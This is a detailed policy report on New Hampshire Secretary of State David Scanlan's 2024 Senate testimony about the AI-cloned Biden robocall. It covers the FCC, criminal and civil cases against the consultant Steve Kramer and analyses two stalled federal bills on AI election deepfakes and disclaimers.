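# David Scanlan's April 2024 Senate testimony and the stalled federal bills on election deepfakes

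## The New Hampshire robocall and what existing law did about it

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The recording was a deepfake, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, described the episode to a US Senate subcommittee on April 16, 2024, and senators cited it as a reason to pass two bills on AI in federal election campaigns. Congress has passed neither. Regulators, prosecutors and private plaintiffs had to rely on existing laws, with varying success.

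### The call

People who picked up heard what sounded like Biden complaining that Republicans were pushing Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in the Republican primary. The voice said, "What a bunch of malarkey," a favorite phrase of Biden's, and then, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The advice rested on a falsehood, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. A transcript appears in *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the decision in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, later fined the man responsible.

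Biden was not on the ballot for New Hampshire's January 23 primary. At his request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had taken away the state's traditional early place in the nominating calendar, but the state held an early primary anyway. Biden did not enter the race or campaign there, but supporters organized a write-in drive and he won. The DNC had threatened not to seat the state's delegates at the national convention but later dropped the threat. These details became important at the criminal trial.

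The robocall was also spoofed, meaning that caller ID showed someone else's number. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* identifies the number's owner as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was treasurer of a political committee behind the write-in drive, so the robocall asked voters to do the opposite of what she was asking. The recording also told people to call her number to get off the call list. Her phone began ringing at about 6:17 p.m., and by eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know. One woman told Sullivan that she had just had a call from President Biden and wanted to come off the list.

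Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning, and the White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake. Scanlan, the attorney general and the governor jointly warned people before the vote that the robocall was an illegal attempt to confuse them. In his written Senate statement, *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, Scanlan (2024) estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 Democratic voters received it. Company records that the FCC obtained give a firmer figure of 9,581 calls, the last of them at 7:12 p.m. Some went to answering machines, so the number of people who listened to the message is still unknown.

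Steve Kramer, a political consultant whose firm specialized in get-out-the-vote work, was behind the robocall. The FCC reconstructed his preparations from emails, texts and a recorded interview. On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to place roughly 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, who used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions of the audio a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150 through the payment app Venmo. The FCC did not name the acquaintance, but he was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who appears in the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). Kramer said Carpenter did not know what the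 recording was for.

Kramer found Sullivan's number in campaign finance filings and chose it deliberately. He told investigators that people answer more readily when a call comes from inside the state. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls through a sister company, Life Corporation, and the carrier Lingo Telecom put some of them onto the phone network.

Kramer says he did this as a warning about AI. But he kept quiet for a month and came forward only on February 26, three days after Carpenter had told NBC News about the job. The morning after the calls, Kramer had texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the word "shhhhhhh", and Carpenter said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. This secrecy is odd for someone who wanted publicity. In Kramer's favor, he told Sullivan months later that he had picked her because she was sure to alert the police and the press, which she did. She testified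 she did not believe his explanation. Kramer had earlier done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the nomination, but he said he had acted alone, and the Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

### The FCC's ruling and penalties

The first federal response came within about two weeks, on February 6, 2024, when the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls and told other carriers that they could block Lingo's traffic if it failed to act within 48 hours. Two days later, the commission issued a ruling confirming that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. The Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" and in most cases requires the recipient's prior consent. The ruling interpreted existing law and created no new offense. It addressed consent to the call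 and left open whether a caller may imitate a candidate.

Kramer was fined under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids causing misleading caller ID information to appear with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024. It adopted the order imposing the fine on September 26, with one commissioner dissenting, and released the order on September 30. To calculate the fine, the FCC verified 3,000 of the spoofed calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

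Intent was not difficult to prove, because Kramer had chosen the number, written the script, and known that Sullivan could not take anyone off his list. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer disputed having suppressed turnout, pointing out that Biden won by a wide margin. But under the caller ID law, intent to deceive is enough, so the FCC did not have to show that the trick worked.

The fake voice was secondary to the FCC's case. A violation of the caller ID law, the FCC wrote, "is not dependent on the content of the call", though a cloned voice may help to show what the caller intended. The commission did not accuse either Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA, which Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) singled out as notable. The largest penalty in the affair was therefore for the false number, and Kramer would have owed it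 even if he had used a human impressionist.

The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million under its caller ID rules. Lingo settled in August 2024, agreeing to pay $1 million and to check more carefully who its customers are and whether their caller ID information is genuine.

Kramer had 30 days to pay the fine, after which the Justice Department would take over collection, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. In June 2025 he told the Associated Press that he would not pay. The Center Square, a news service, was still reporting that refusal in November 2025, and no report of a payment has followed.

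In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on cellphones without the prior consent that it had required for such voices. The proposal would allow at most three calls in 30 days and give callers up to 10 days to honor a request to stop, according to *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), written for a consumer group that opposes it. Opponents object that the cap would do little because so many committees and campaigns could each make their own calls. Some state and federal bans on deceptive election messages would stay in place, Swenson (2026) noted in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, but an elections specialist she interviewed thought the change could weaken a major deterrent. By late October an FCC spokesperson had told Reuters that the agency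 had "zero plans" to act on the petition, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The waiver would not have spared Kramer his fine, which was not based on a lack of consent.

### The criminal trial

New Hampshire brought the only criminal case. In May 2024 prosecutors charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. The felony charges accused him of trying to keep people from voting through "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds or information". The Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot* gives the initial total as 26 charges. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) explains that the cases began in several counties and ended in a single trial in Belknap County, with 11 counts of each kind. Each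 felony count carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanor up to one.

Kramer admitted sending the robocall but argued that the voter suppression law did not apply. He said the primary was a straw poll, not a real election, because the DNC had refused to sanction it. Prosecutors tried to exclude this argument as irrelevant and confusing. In March 2025 Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it, reasoning that what the DNC had done, and how Kramer interpreted it, could help show why he sent the robocall and what he meant it to achieve. She also accepted as fact that the state had held its presidential primary as the law defines it, but the Associated Press reported that jurors did not have to agree with her.

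The defense argued more narrowly against the impersonation charges, noting that the recording never mentions Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

The trial opened on June 5, 2025, and on June 13 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense, an inference from the verdict. The jurors may have accepted the straw-poll argument, or believed Kramer's account of his motives and doubted that he meant to stop anyone from voting.

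The acquittal is weak evidence that state law cannot deal with deepfakes. The straw-poll argument depended on a dispute between New Hampshire and the national party that had nothing to do with AI. That argument would not be available in an ordinary election, and neither would the claim that the person imitated was not a candidate. The argument about the missing name is more likely to come up again. A cloned voice identifies its owner without any name, and it may be unclear whether that is enough under a statute written for human callers.

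### The civil suit

On March 14, 2024, the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that promotes voting, joined its New Hampshire branch and individual voters in suing Kramer, Lingo and Life Corporation in federal court. They added Voice Broadcasting as a defendant in May. They sued under the federal TCPA and section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or attempting to do so. They also sued under two New Hampshire statutes. One requires prerecorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who is paying for them, and the other forbids misrepresenting the origin of a political call.

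The Voting Rights Act claim was the most ambitious of the four, because the robocall contained no explicit threat. The plaintiffs argued that it contained an implied one, that voting on Tuesday would hurt both the listener's vote in November and Biden's campaign. In March 2025 the court held that they had plausibly alleged attempted intimidation or coercion, and refused to dismiss the claim.

All three companies settled. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation accepted a consent judgment, which the court approved on May 29, 2025. They acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promised a compliance plan, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025). Kramer never answered the complaint, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment.

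Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended granting it in October 2025. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that the acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they arose under different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. She recommended $7,500 for each of three voters, all of whom had recognized the call as fake and voted anyway. That amount was $500 under the TCPA plus $2,000 under the state laws, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly.

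Judge Steven McAuliffe adopted the recommendation on November 20, 2025, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, the case page of Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. The judgment awards a total of $22,500 in damages and permanently bars Kramer from a list of acts nationwide, including using an automatic dialer for election calls with a recording that convincingly misrepresents what someone said, unless that person has consented. This ban applies only to Kramer, and it is the only outcome of the affair that deals directly with deepfakes.

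The ruling is probably not the important precedent that Free Speech For People calls it. It was a default judgment, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as conceded, and no one argued Kramer's side. Courts also disagree on whether private parties can sue under section 11(b). Saint-Marc noted the split and assumed, without deciding, that they can.

### Were there "no Federal remedies"?

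Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the April 2024 hearing, told Scanlan that New Hampshire was investigating under its own law "but there're no Federal remedies" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2025, the official record). Taken literally, the statement was already wrong. The FCC had issued its AI voice ruling and its order to Lingo more than two months earlier, and the League had sued under two federal statutes a month earlier. The proposed $6 million fine came five weeks after the hearing.

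Blumenthal may have meant something narrower, because he next asked whether it would help to have federal criminal penalties "specifically aimed at this kind of deception". If so, he had a point. The Justice Department worked with the FCC on its investigation and filed a statement in the League's suit, but only New Hampshire brought criminal charges against Kramer, and they failed. None of the federal laws that the FCC and the League used against Kramer makes it an offense to fake a candidate's voice.

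Those laws applied because Kramer delivered the message by telephone, without consent from the people he called, and under someone else's number. If he had posted the same audio on a social network, neither the caller ID law nor the TCPA would have covered it. The League would have had only section 11(b), and the court had merely assumed that the League could use it.

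## What Scanlan told the subcommittee

David Scanlan was the only election official among the four witnesses on April 16, 2024. He is a Republican who served eight terms in the New Hampshire House of Representatives, including one as majority leader, and then spent 20 years as deputy to Bill Gardner, who oversaw the state's elections for 45 years. Scanlan took over when Gardner stepped down in January 2022, according to the Associated Press' *Scanlan sworn in as New Hampshire secretary of state* (2022). The state legislature elects the secretary of state for two-year terms. It elected Scanlan to his first full term in December 2022 by 237 votes to 175, the Concord Monitor reported, and re-elected him in December 2024, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

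On December 2, 2026, New Hampshire legislators voted 246 to 154 to replace Scanlan as secretary of state with Carleigh Beriont, a Democrat who had run for Congress earlier that year. Matherly (2026), in *Democrats elect Carleigh Beriont as N.H. Secretary of State, ousting Scanlan*, attributed the result to frustration with recent Republican election laws. Rogers and Barrick (2026), in *Carleigh Beriont chosen as NH secretary of state*, reported that Beriont had promised to expand ballot access.

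### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, "Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes", which lasted a little over an hour and a half. Blumenthal, a Democrat, presided. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. He was the only one of the subcommittee's five Republicans listed as present in the committee's official record. The other Democrats who attended were Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, Alex Padilla of California and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island.

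The other three witnesses ran technology companies. Zohaib Ahmed's firm, Resemble AI, makes AI voices and tools for spotting them. Ben Colman's Reality Defender and Rijul Gupta's Deep Media sold detection tools. They knew the technology far better than Scanlan did, but they stood to gain from some of the rules they recommended. Colman told Hawley, "We need regulations to require the platforms themselves to use us."

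Blumenthal began by playing the robocall. The official record contains only a note that a video was shown, but Iyer (2024) transcribed the words in *Transcript*. The clip included an argument that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans re-elect Donald Trump. Klobuchar said she had not heard the recording before.

### How he described the robocall

Scanlan first heard of the robocall on the Sunday evening, when reporters called to ask what he knew about it. He told the senators he "went to bed that night wondering what was up". By Monday morning, after he had talked with the attorney general's office, it was clear to him that someone had used AI to copy Biden's voice.

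Scanlan called the robocall voter suppression in his written and spoken testimony. A jury later acquitted Kramer of that offense. That does not make Scanlan's description unreasonable, because the call told people not to vote and gave them a false reason, whatever prosecutors could prove about Kramer's intent.

Scanlan was less impressed by the technology. He wrote that AI "was only a tool to accomplish the goal" and that a live impersonator could have done the same. At the hearing he called the robocall "kind of primitive" in hindsight. Colman rated it "arguably medium-level", but Klobuchar said it was "just impossible to tell" that the voice was not Biden's. The three voters who later won damages had all recognized that the call was fake, while one woman who phoned Kathy Sullivan believed that the president had called her.

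Scanlan was troubled by how easily someone with little experience of AI had made the recording. That ease is a reason to treat AI differently from an impressionist, even if both can produce the same call. Without AI software, a campaign trickster has to find a good impressionist who will take the job, and good impressionists are scarce.

He also asked the senators to imagine the same trick with video. A fake could show a candidate in a compromising situation that never happened, or a state election official giving out false information about voting. The second example led to one of his proposals.

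Scanlan did not want to outlaw every fake. He said he had found some AI videos of prominent politicians funny, partly because they were so obviously fake. In his written statement he asked at what point an AI-generated message stops being parody or satire, which free speech protects, and becomes "something more malicious and illegal". He did not answer the question there, and at the hearing he offered only a rough test, that the law should target AI that is "intentionally deceptive and malicious".

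### Did it keep anyone from voting?

Scanlan said in his opening statement that the robocall "did not seem to have an impact on that election". Blumenthal replied that nobody could be certain what the vote would have been without it, and Scanlan agreed, saying "we truly don't know what the impact was". His written statement had already said that it was hard to know whether anyone had stayed home.

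Scanlan cited turnout as evidence, telling the senators that New Hampshire had set records in both the Republican and Democratic primaries. The Concord Monitor's *Voter turnout beats record in NH GOP primary* (2024) confirms the Republican record, reporting that nearly 318,000 people voted, more than in any earlier presidential primary of either party in the state. But Kramer aimed his message at Democratic voters, so high Republican turnout is very weak evidence of whether it worked.

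In calling Democratic turnout a record, Scanlan was comparing 2024 only with other Democratic primaries in which a sitting president was seeking a second term. Turnout was far below the party's overall record. Democrats cast 300,622 ballots in their open 2020 primary, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported from the secretary of state's figures. The day after the 2024 vote, PBS's *Voter turnout in 2024 New Hampshire GOP primary eclipses record* (2024) ranked the two parties' combined turnout fourth in state history, behind a high of about 539,000 in 2016. Because the 2024 total was below that high, subtracting the Republican votes leaves fewer than about 221,000 for the Democrats, more than a quarter below 2020.

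Scanlan gave no vote totals for the narrower record. It may well be right, but between 1980 and 2020 a Democratic president sought renomination in New Hampshire only three times, according to ElectionStats, a database of the state's results. Jimmy Carter won with 49% in 1980, Bill Clinton with 84% in 1996 and Barack Obama with 81% in 2012. Clinton and Obama won so easily that their supporters had little reason to turn out. The 2024 primary had a challenger and a write-in drive, so higher turnout than in 1996 or 2012 would be unsurprising with or without a robocall.

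Even a solid turnout record could not show that the robocall had no effect, because a statewide total is too coarse to reveal a small loss. If one in twenty of Kramer's 9,581 calls had kept a voter at home, the loss would have been about 480 votes, while the party's turnout record rose by nearly 12,000 between 2008 and 2020. A successful write-in drive could easily offset a loss of a few hundred, and news coverage of the fake may have prompted some annoyed Democrats to vote who would otherwise have skipped an unsanctioned primary. A better test would compare turnout among the people on Kramer's call list with turnout among similar voters he did not call.

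Scanlan's larger fear, which did not depend on these numbers, was that AI could "actually bring down an election", as he told Hirono. When Blumenthal later asked him to explain, Scanlan said that people take part as long as they trust the result. If they come to believe that someone has manipulated the outcome, fewer will vote, and it would take only "one really serious event" to plant that doubt. Lost trust would be very hard to win back. The New Hampshire robocall was not such an event, since officials exposed it within a day and nobody disputed the result.

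### What he wanted done

Most of Scanlan's proposals are in his written statement. He wanted a disclosure on any message to voters that contains AI-generated content, a quick official response to false messages, and prosecution of malicious attempts to suppress votes or manipulate an election's outcome. He also asked for more spending on voter education and for election officials to have the same legal protection from deepfakes as candidates.

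As worded, the disclosure proposal would cover a harmless AI illustration in a campaign mailing as well as a faked recording of the president. It also fits poorly with Scanlan's remark that AI is only a tool, because a human impressionist reading Kramer's script would not have had to disclose anything. A label warns listeners only if the sender adds it, and Kramer, who used another person's phone number to hide his identity, would hardly have announced that the voice was fake. A disclosure rule could still have made him easier to punish, since a missing label is simpler to prove than a motive.

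The state's joint warning before the primary had already shown that a quick response was possible, and Scanlan gave the press much of the credit. Reporters covering the primary were looking for a story, he said, "especially when things are running very, very smoothly", and they covered this one quickly. Few elections get that kind of attention, as Blumenthal noted in his opening remarks. A fake Biden draws national coverage, he said, but a deepfake in a city council race may circulate in a town whose newspaper has closed, with nobody to correct it.

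Scanlan had some experience with educating voters. For several election cycles, the National Association of Secretaries of State had been running a campaign that presented election officials as the "Trusted Source" on how to vote. In 2022 he had set up a bipartisan Special Committee on Voter Confidence, which traveled around the state and took public comments. This convinced him that officials should make elections as transparent as possible and do much better at explaining the checks in every polling place.

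Hirono was not sure this would be enough. She said voters usually learn about a fake after it has reached them, and she asked whether states were warning people in advance. Scanlan said New Hampshire was trying to raise awareness and added, "I don't know that we can do any more than that." He admitted he did not know how to deal with a very realistic deepfake in real time, which is a weakness in a plan that relies on fast correction.

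### Federal and state roles

When Blumenthal asked about new federal criminal penalties, Scanlan first discussed the state's investigation, then said he believed there was "a Federal component" because deepfakes would become a national problem. He praised Cait Conley of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps states protect their election systems. Conley had toured polling places with him on primary day to gauge how far the robocall had spread.

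Scanlan said deepfakes in a national election would come from all over the country or from abroad, and he wanted a uniform approach to them, backed by federal power. He would welcome federal help with local incidents, but he thought those cases should stay with state law enforcement and the attorney general. Courthouse News quoted his call for uniformity but left out his reservation about local cases, which made him sound more eager for federal control than he was.

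It is also not obvious where Scanlan draws the line. The robocall concerned a presidential contest and used companies outside New Hampshire, but it went to voters in one state and told them to skip that state's primary. He never said which side of the line the call was on, though in practice he was content for New Hampshire to prosecute.

Scanlan also divided responsibility for voter education between the states and the federal government. He told Hirono that states are best placed to speak to their own voters because each runs its elections differently. When she asked, "Are they, though?", he held to his view but said that Washington should assist and that the message had to be uniform. When Klobuchar asked what federal support would help besides stronger laws, he spoke mainly about explaining elections to people who get their news on their phones and believe what they see there.

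Whitehouse, a former prosecutor, asked which gaps in criminal law Congress should fill. Scanlan did not name any. He said New Hampshire was probably the first state to investigate an election deepfake and would probably have to go through the prosecution to learn "where the gaps are". He offered to report back once the case was over. The case revealed less than he had hoped, because the defense relied heavily on that primary's unusual status.

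### How the senators used the robocall

Scanlan treated the robocall as a crime that his state had caught in time and was still learning from, while the senators who led the hearing saw it as a reason to vote on legislation at once. Blumenthal stressed how little skill it had taken. He said a street magician had made the recording, so "imagine what Vladimir Putin or China can do". He told his colleagues that Congress had an obligation to act and that bipartisan bills were "ready to go, right now". He named several, including the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act ("the deepfake bill"), which would ban certain deceptive AI media about federal candidates.

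Hawley agreed with all of it and criticized the Senate's leaders. He asked whether the country would need "an electoral disaster" before Congress acted, and called on both parties' leaders to schedule a vote. His office repeated the criticism the same day in *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024).

Klobuchar was the deepfake bill's lead sponsor and chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which had to approve it first. She said she was scheduling a markup, where the committee could amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. She wanted a strong vote so the bill could move to the floor immediately, because "the elections are upon us". Eleven states had already passed laws on election deepfakes, she said, but these did not cover federal races. The committee would also take up a bill requiring disclaimers on other AI-generated political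 ads. She did not think labels could deal with the worst fakes, because viewers might not notice the labels. Scanlan's written proposals, by contrast, relied on disclosure and did not include a ban.

Scanlan endorsed neither bill by name in his written statement or at the hearing. Among the other witnesses, Colman applauded the deepfake bill by name, and Ahmed supported "the proposed legislation" requiring clear labels on AI-generated content. When Blumenthal invited final comments, the three executives spoke but Scanlan did not. The published record includes later written answers from Ahmed and Gupta but none from Scanlan.

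Blumenthal also sought the whole panel's support for a much larger plan, which he and Hawley had drawn up, for an independent AI regulator with licensing and safety testing. He said that, to save time, he was assuming all the witnesses agreed that some such framework made sense. Scanlan never replied, but his silence is not evidence that he agreed. His testimony is best read as support for some federal action against deepfakes in national elections, with its form left to Congress.

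### House Bill 1596

Scanlan discussed only one bill in detail, House Bill 1596, which was before his own state's legislature. It would prohibit deepfakes of candidates within 90 days of an election unless they carried a prominent disclosure. He said the bill did not yet protect election officials but should, to help them keep their credibility with voters.

The state House had already passed the bill when Scanlan testified. The Senate amended it in May, and on May 30 the House voted 182 to 168 to ask for a conference committee, in which members of both chambers settle their differences. According to LegiScan's *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2024), legislators adopted the committee's version on June 13 and Governor Chris Sununu signed it on August 2, less than four months after the hearing. Eight of the bill's sponsors were Democrats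 and three were Republicans.

The final law includes the protection Scanlan wanted. Richardson (2024) reported in *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads* that election officials as well as candidates can sue over a deceptive deepfake of themselves. It is unclear whether legislators added this because Scanlan asked, though he was well placed to persuade them. Winger (2026), who considers Scanlan hostile to minor parties, wrote in *New Hampshire Gets a New Secretary of State* that the state's secretaries of state have great influence over election bills.

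The law probably would not cover a repeat of the robocall. *New Hampshire*, the law firm Orrick's summary of the state's AI rules, describes the ban as covering deepfakes of a candidate, election official or party "on the state or local ballot". Biden's name was not on the ballot, so Kramer's lawyers could have argued that the law did not protect him. The right to sue also belongs to the person depicted, so Biden might have had a claim under this law, but the voters who answered the phone would not.

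## What the two bills would have done about such a call

If both bills had been law in January 2024, Kramer would probably have violated both. Neither would have stopped his calls, and only Biden could have sued him under them.

Senator Klobuchar, with Hawley and three other senators, introduced the deepfake bill on September 12, 2023, four months before the robocall. On March 6, 2024, about six weeks after the robocall, she and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act ("the disclaimer bill"). Both bills would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act, the 1971 law on federal campaign money and advertising. The Senate Rules Committee rewrote both before sending them to the full Senate on May 15, 2024, so some criticisms of the original texts no longer apply.

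### The deepfake bill

The committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), would forbid anyone to "knowingly distribute" materially deceptive AI media of a candidate for federal office (a "covered individual"). The distributor's purpose must be to influence an election or raise money. The ban would also apply to public communications that promote or attack a federal candidate, even if the fake depicts someone else.

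To count as deceptive, an image, recording or video must be made by AI and appear authentic. It must also be able to mislead a reasonable person who considers its quality and where it appeared. That person must either believe that someone really said or did what the media shows, or get a "fundamentally different" impression from the one the unaltered original would give. The bill does not define "materially".

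Satire and parody would be exempt. Broadcasters and streaming services could show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question. Newspapers, magazines and online publications that regularly carry general news could publish one if they stated clearly that it was inaccurate.

A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in a banned deepfake could ask a court to stop its distribution and sue for damages. The candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. The court could make the loser of a damages claim pay the winner's legal fees. The bill contains no criminal penalty, although Blumenthal had asked Scanlan about one.

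Most of this fits the robocall easily. The ban covers audio distributed by any means, including phone calls. Kramer knew the voice was fake because he had ordered the recording. His lawyers' point that the recording never mentions Biden's name would have helped him little, since a candidate could sue over the use of his voice alone.

Biden's absence from the New Hampshire ballot would probably not have mattered either. The Federal Election Campaign Act defines a candidate as someone who seeks federal office and has raised or spent more than $5,000, and Biden had been running for re-election since the previous spring. The Act's definition of an election includes primaries in which voters express a preference for a presidential nominee, whether or not the national party approves. That would have made it much harder to argue that the primary was only a straw poll.

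Kramer's best defense would have been his claim that he wanted to warn people about AI. Biden would have had to show by clear and convincing evidence that Kramer wanted to influence the election. That standard is easier to meet than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that New Hampshire's prosecutors needed, and Kramer's month of silence would have counted against him.

The voters who answered the phone could not have sued under this bill, and neither could Kathy Sullivan, whose number Kramer used. They could have complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the Act. Biden would have had little reason to sue. He won the primary, so he would have struggled to show how the robocall had harmed him, and the bill sets no minimum award. The three voters who won damages from Kramer did not have this problem, because the TCPA sets a fixed sum for each illegal call.

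A court order would have come too late. The bill would give these cases priority but sets no deadline for a ruling. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but Kramer's last call went out at 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, before any official had confirmed that the voice was fake. On Monday nobody could have told a judge whom to restrain. Tracing the robocall's source took up to three weeks, according to *Testimony* (Czerniawski and Blackburn, 2024), a letter opposing both bills from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity. An order would be more useful against a video that stays online for weeks, if the candidate can find out who posted it and an American court can reach that person.

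### The disclaimer bill

The disclaimer bill would apply to paid political messages whether or not they deceive anyone. The committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024), covers broadcasting, print, billboards, mail, telephone banks, the internet and any other general political advertising. The rule would apply to a message that urged people to vote for or against a candidate, asked for campaign money, or referred to a candidate between 120 days before a primary and the day of the general election. For New Hampshire in 2024, that period would have run from September 25, 2023 to November 5, 2024. Using a candidate's voice counts as referring to the candidate.

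The message would have to include a clear notice if AI had created or materially altered any of its images, audio or video. An audio ad would comply if it began or ended with a spoken statement, at least four seconds long, that named whoever paid for the ad and said they had used AI to generate its contents. Cropping, resizing, color correction and cosmetic touch-ups would need no notice unless they fundamentally changed what a reasonable person would understand.

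The FEC could fine violators up to $50,000 for each communication. Anyone who failed to respond in time to the commission's notice of a complaint would be admitting the facts alleged in it.

This bill fits the robocall even better than the deepfake bill does. The Federal Election Campaign Act already defines a telephone bank as more than 500 substantially similar calls within 30 days. Kramer hired a company to place 9,581 calls in a candidate's voice two days before a primary, and his motive would not have mattered under the bill.

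But the fine might have been small. The bill leaves unclear whether thousands of identical calls are one communication or thousands. It directs the FEC to consider "how broadly the communication is distributed" when setting fines, which suggests that all the calls would count as one. In that case Kramer would have faced a fine of at most $50,000, less than 1% of what the FCC fined him.

A voter who heard the president's voice and then a statement that Steve Kramer had generated it with AI would not have been fooled for long. But Kramer probably would not have included that statement, since he had already ignored New Hampshire's own rule on identifying who is behind such calls. A notice requirement is more likely to change the habits of campaigns that want to obey the law.

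### What Scanlan wanted and the bills left out

The disclaimer bill partly matches Scanlan's request for a disclosure on AI-generated messages to voters, but it leaves out unpaid messages, minor edits and messages unrelated to a candidate. Neither bill provides for a rapid official response, voter education or new prosecutions. The committee was also considering a third bill, which would have had the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election offices, help write voluntary guidelines on AI. Czerniawski and Blackburn opposed that bill, saying it would duplicate existing work.

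Neither bill includes the protection for election officials that Scanlan requested. The bills would not cover a faked recording of Scanlan telling voters that the polls had closed early unless the message also involved a federal candidate. Even then, Scanlan could not sue, because the deepfake bill gives that right only to candidates.

Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, unintentionally illustrated this gap at a September 2023 Senate Rules Committee hearing (*AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023). He recalled a paper leaflet that told people whose last names began with A through L to vote on Tuesday and everyone else to vote on Wednesday. He asked senators to imagine a deepfake spreading the same lie, then praised the deepfake bill. But that bill would not cover his example if the deepfake showed an election official and no candidate.

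The omission is odd, because lies about when and how to vote are the kind of election speech the government can most safely ban.

### The First Amendment objection

Ari Cohn, then a lawyer at the technology think tank TechFreedom, based his case against the deepfake bill on that distinction. In *AI and the Future of our Elections* (Cohn, 2023), his written testimony for the hearing at which Simon spoke, he separated lies about the voting process from false or misleading claims in political debate. He accepted that the government has wide power over lies about the voting process. He cited the prosecution of a man whose posts told people they could vote by text message, and cases over robocalls to Black neighborhoods that claimed police and debt collectors would use mail-in voters' personal information.

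Cohn thought existing laws already covered such lies, whatever technology spread them. Those laws have since proved less dependable than he expected. An appeals court overturned the text-message conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy, a setback that Gardner and Cleland (2026) mention in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer the same summer.

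On political debate, Cohn argues that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies unless they fall under a traditional exception such as fraud or defamation. The Supreme Court said so in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. In Cohn's view, the deepfake bill goes beyond those exceptions because it applies even if nobody relies on the fake or is harmed by it. It would also ban deepfakes that flatter a candidate. The original bill tried to avoid this problem by declaring every violation to be defamation, but the committee removed that clause.

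Courts would therefore apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government would have to show that the ban was necessary to serve a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Cohn thought it would fail at each step:

- He saw no evidence of a real problem, since deepfakes had played no meaningful part in the 2020 election.
- He considered the ban too broad because it applies all year and even to a clip sent to a relative. It could also punish a fake that makes a fair point about a candidate's views.
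- He also considered it too narrow, because it ignores deceptive editing done without AI and cannot reach people abroad.
- He believed that true speech could correct a deepfake, as it corrects other political lies.

The robocall weakens the first of these objections. Cohn wrote before it happened, and afterward Congress could point to an actual deepfake in an election, though not to evidence that it changed any votes. But the robocall also supports his confidence that fakes will be corrected, since officials and reporters exposed it within a day. Blumenthal's worry that nobody would correct a fake in a city council race is a weak argument for the deepfake bill, which covers only federal candidates.

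The content of the call is a bigger problem for the bill's supporters. Kramer's message relied on a lie about how voting works, which Congress could probably ban by Cohn's own reasoning. The robocall is a good reason to pass a law against such lies, but the deepfake bill would also restrict a great deal of ordinary political argument.

Cohn also worried that candidates might sue over any video they disliked, because no tool could reliably detect whether AI had produced it. The clear and convincing evidence standard would help defendants win such cases, but they would still have to pay for their defense.

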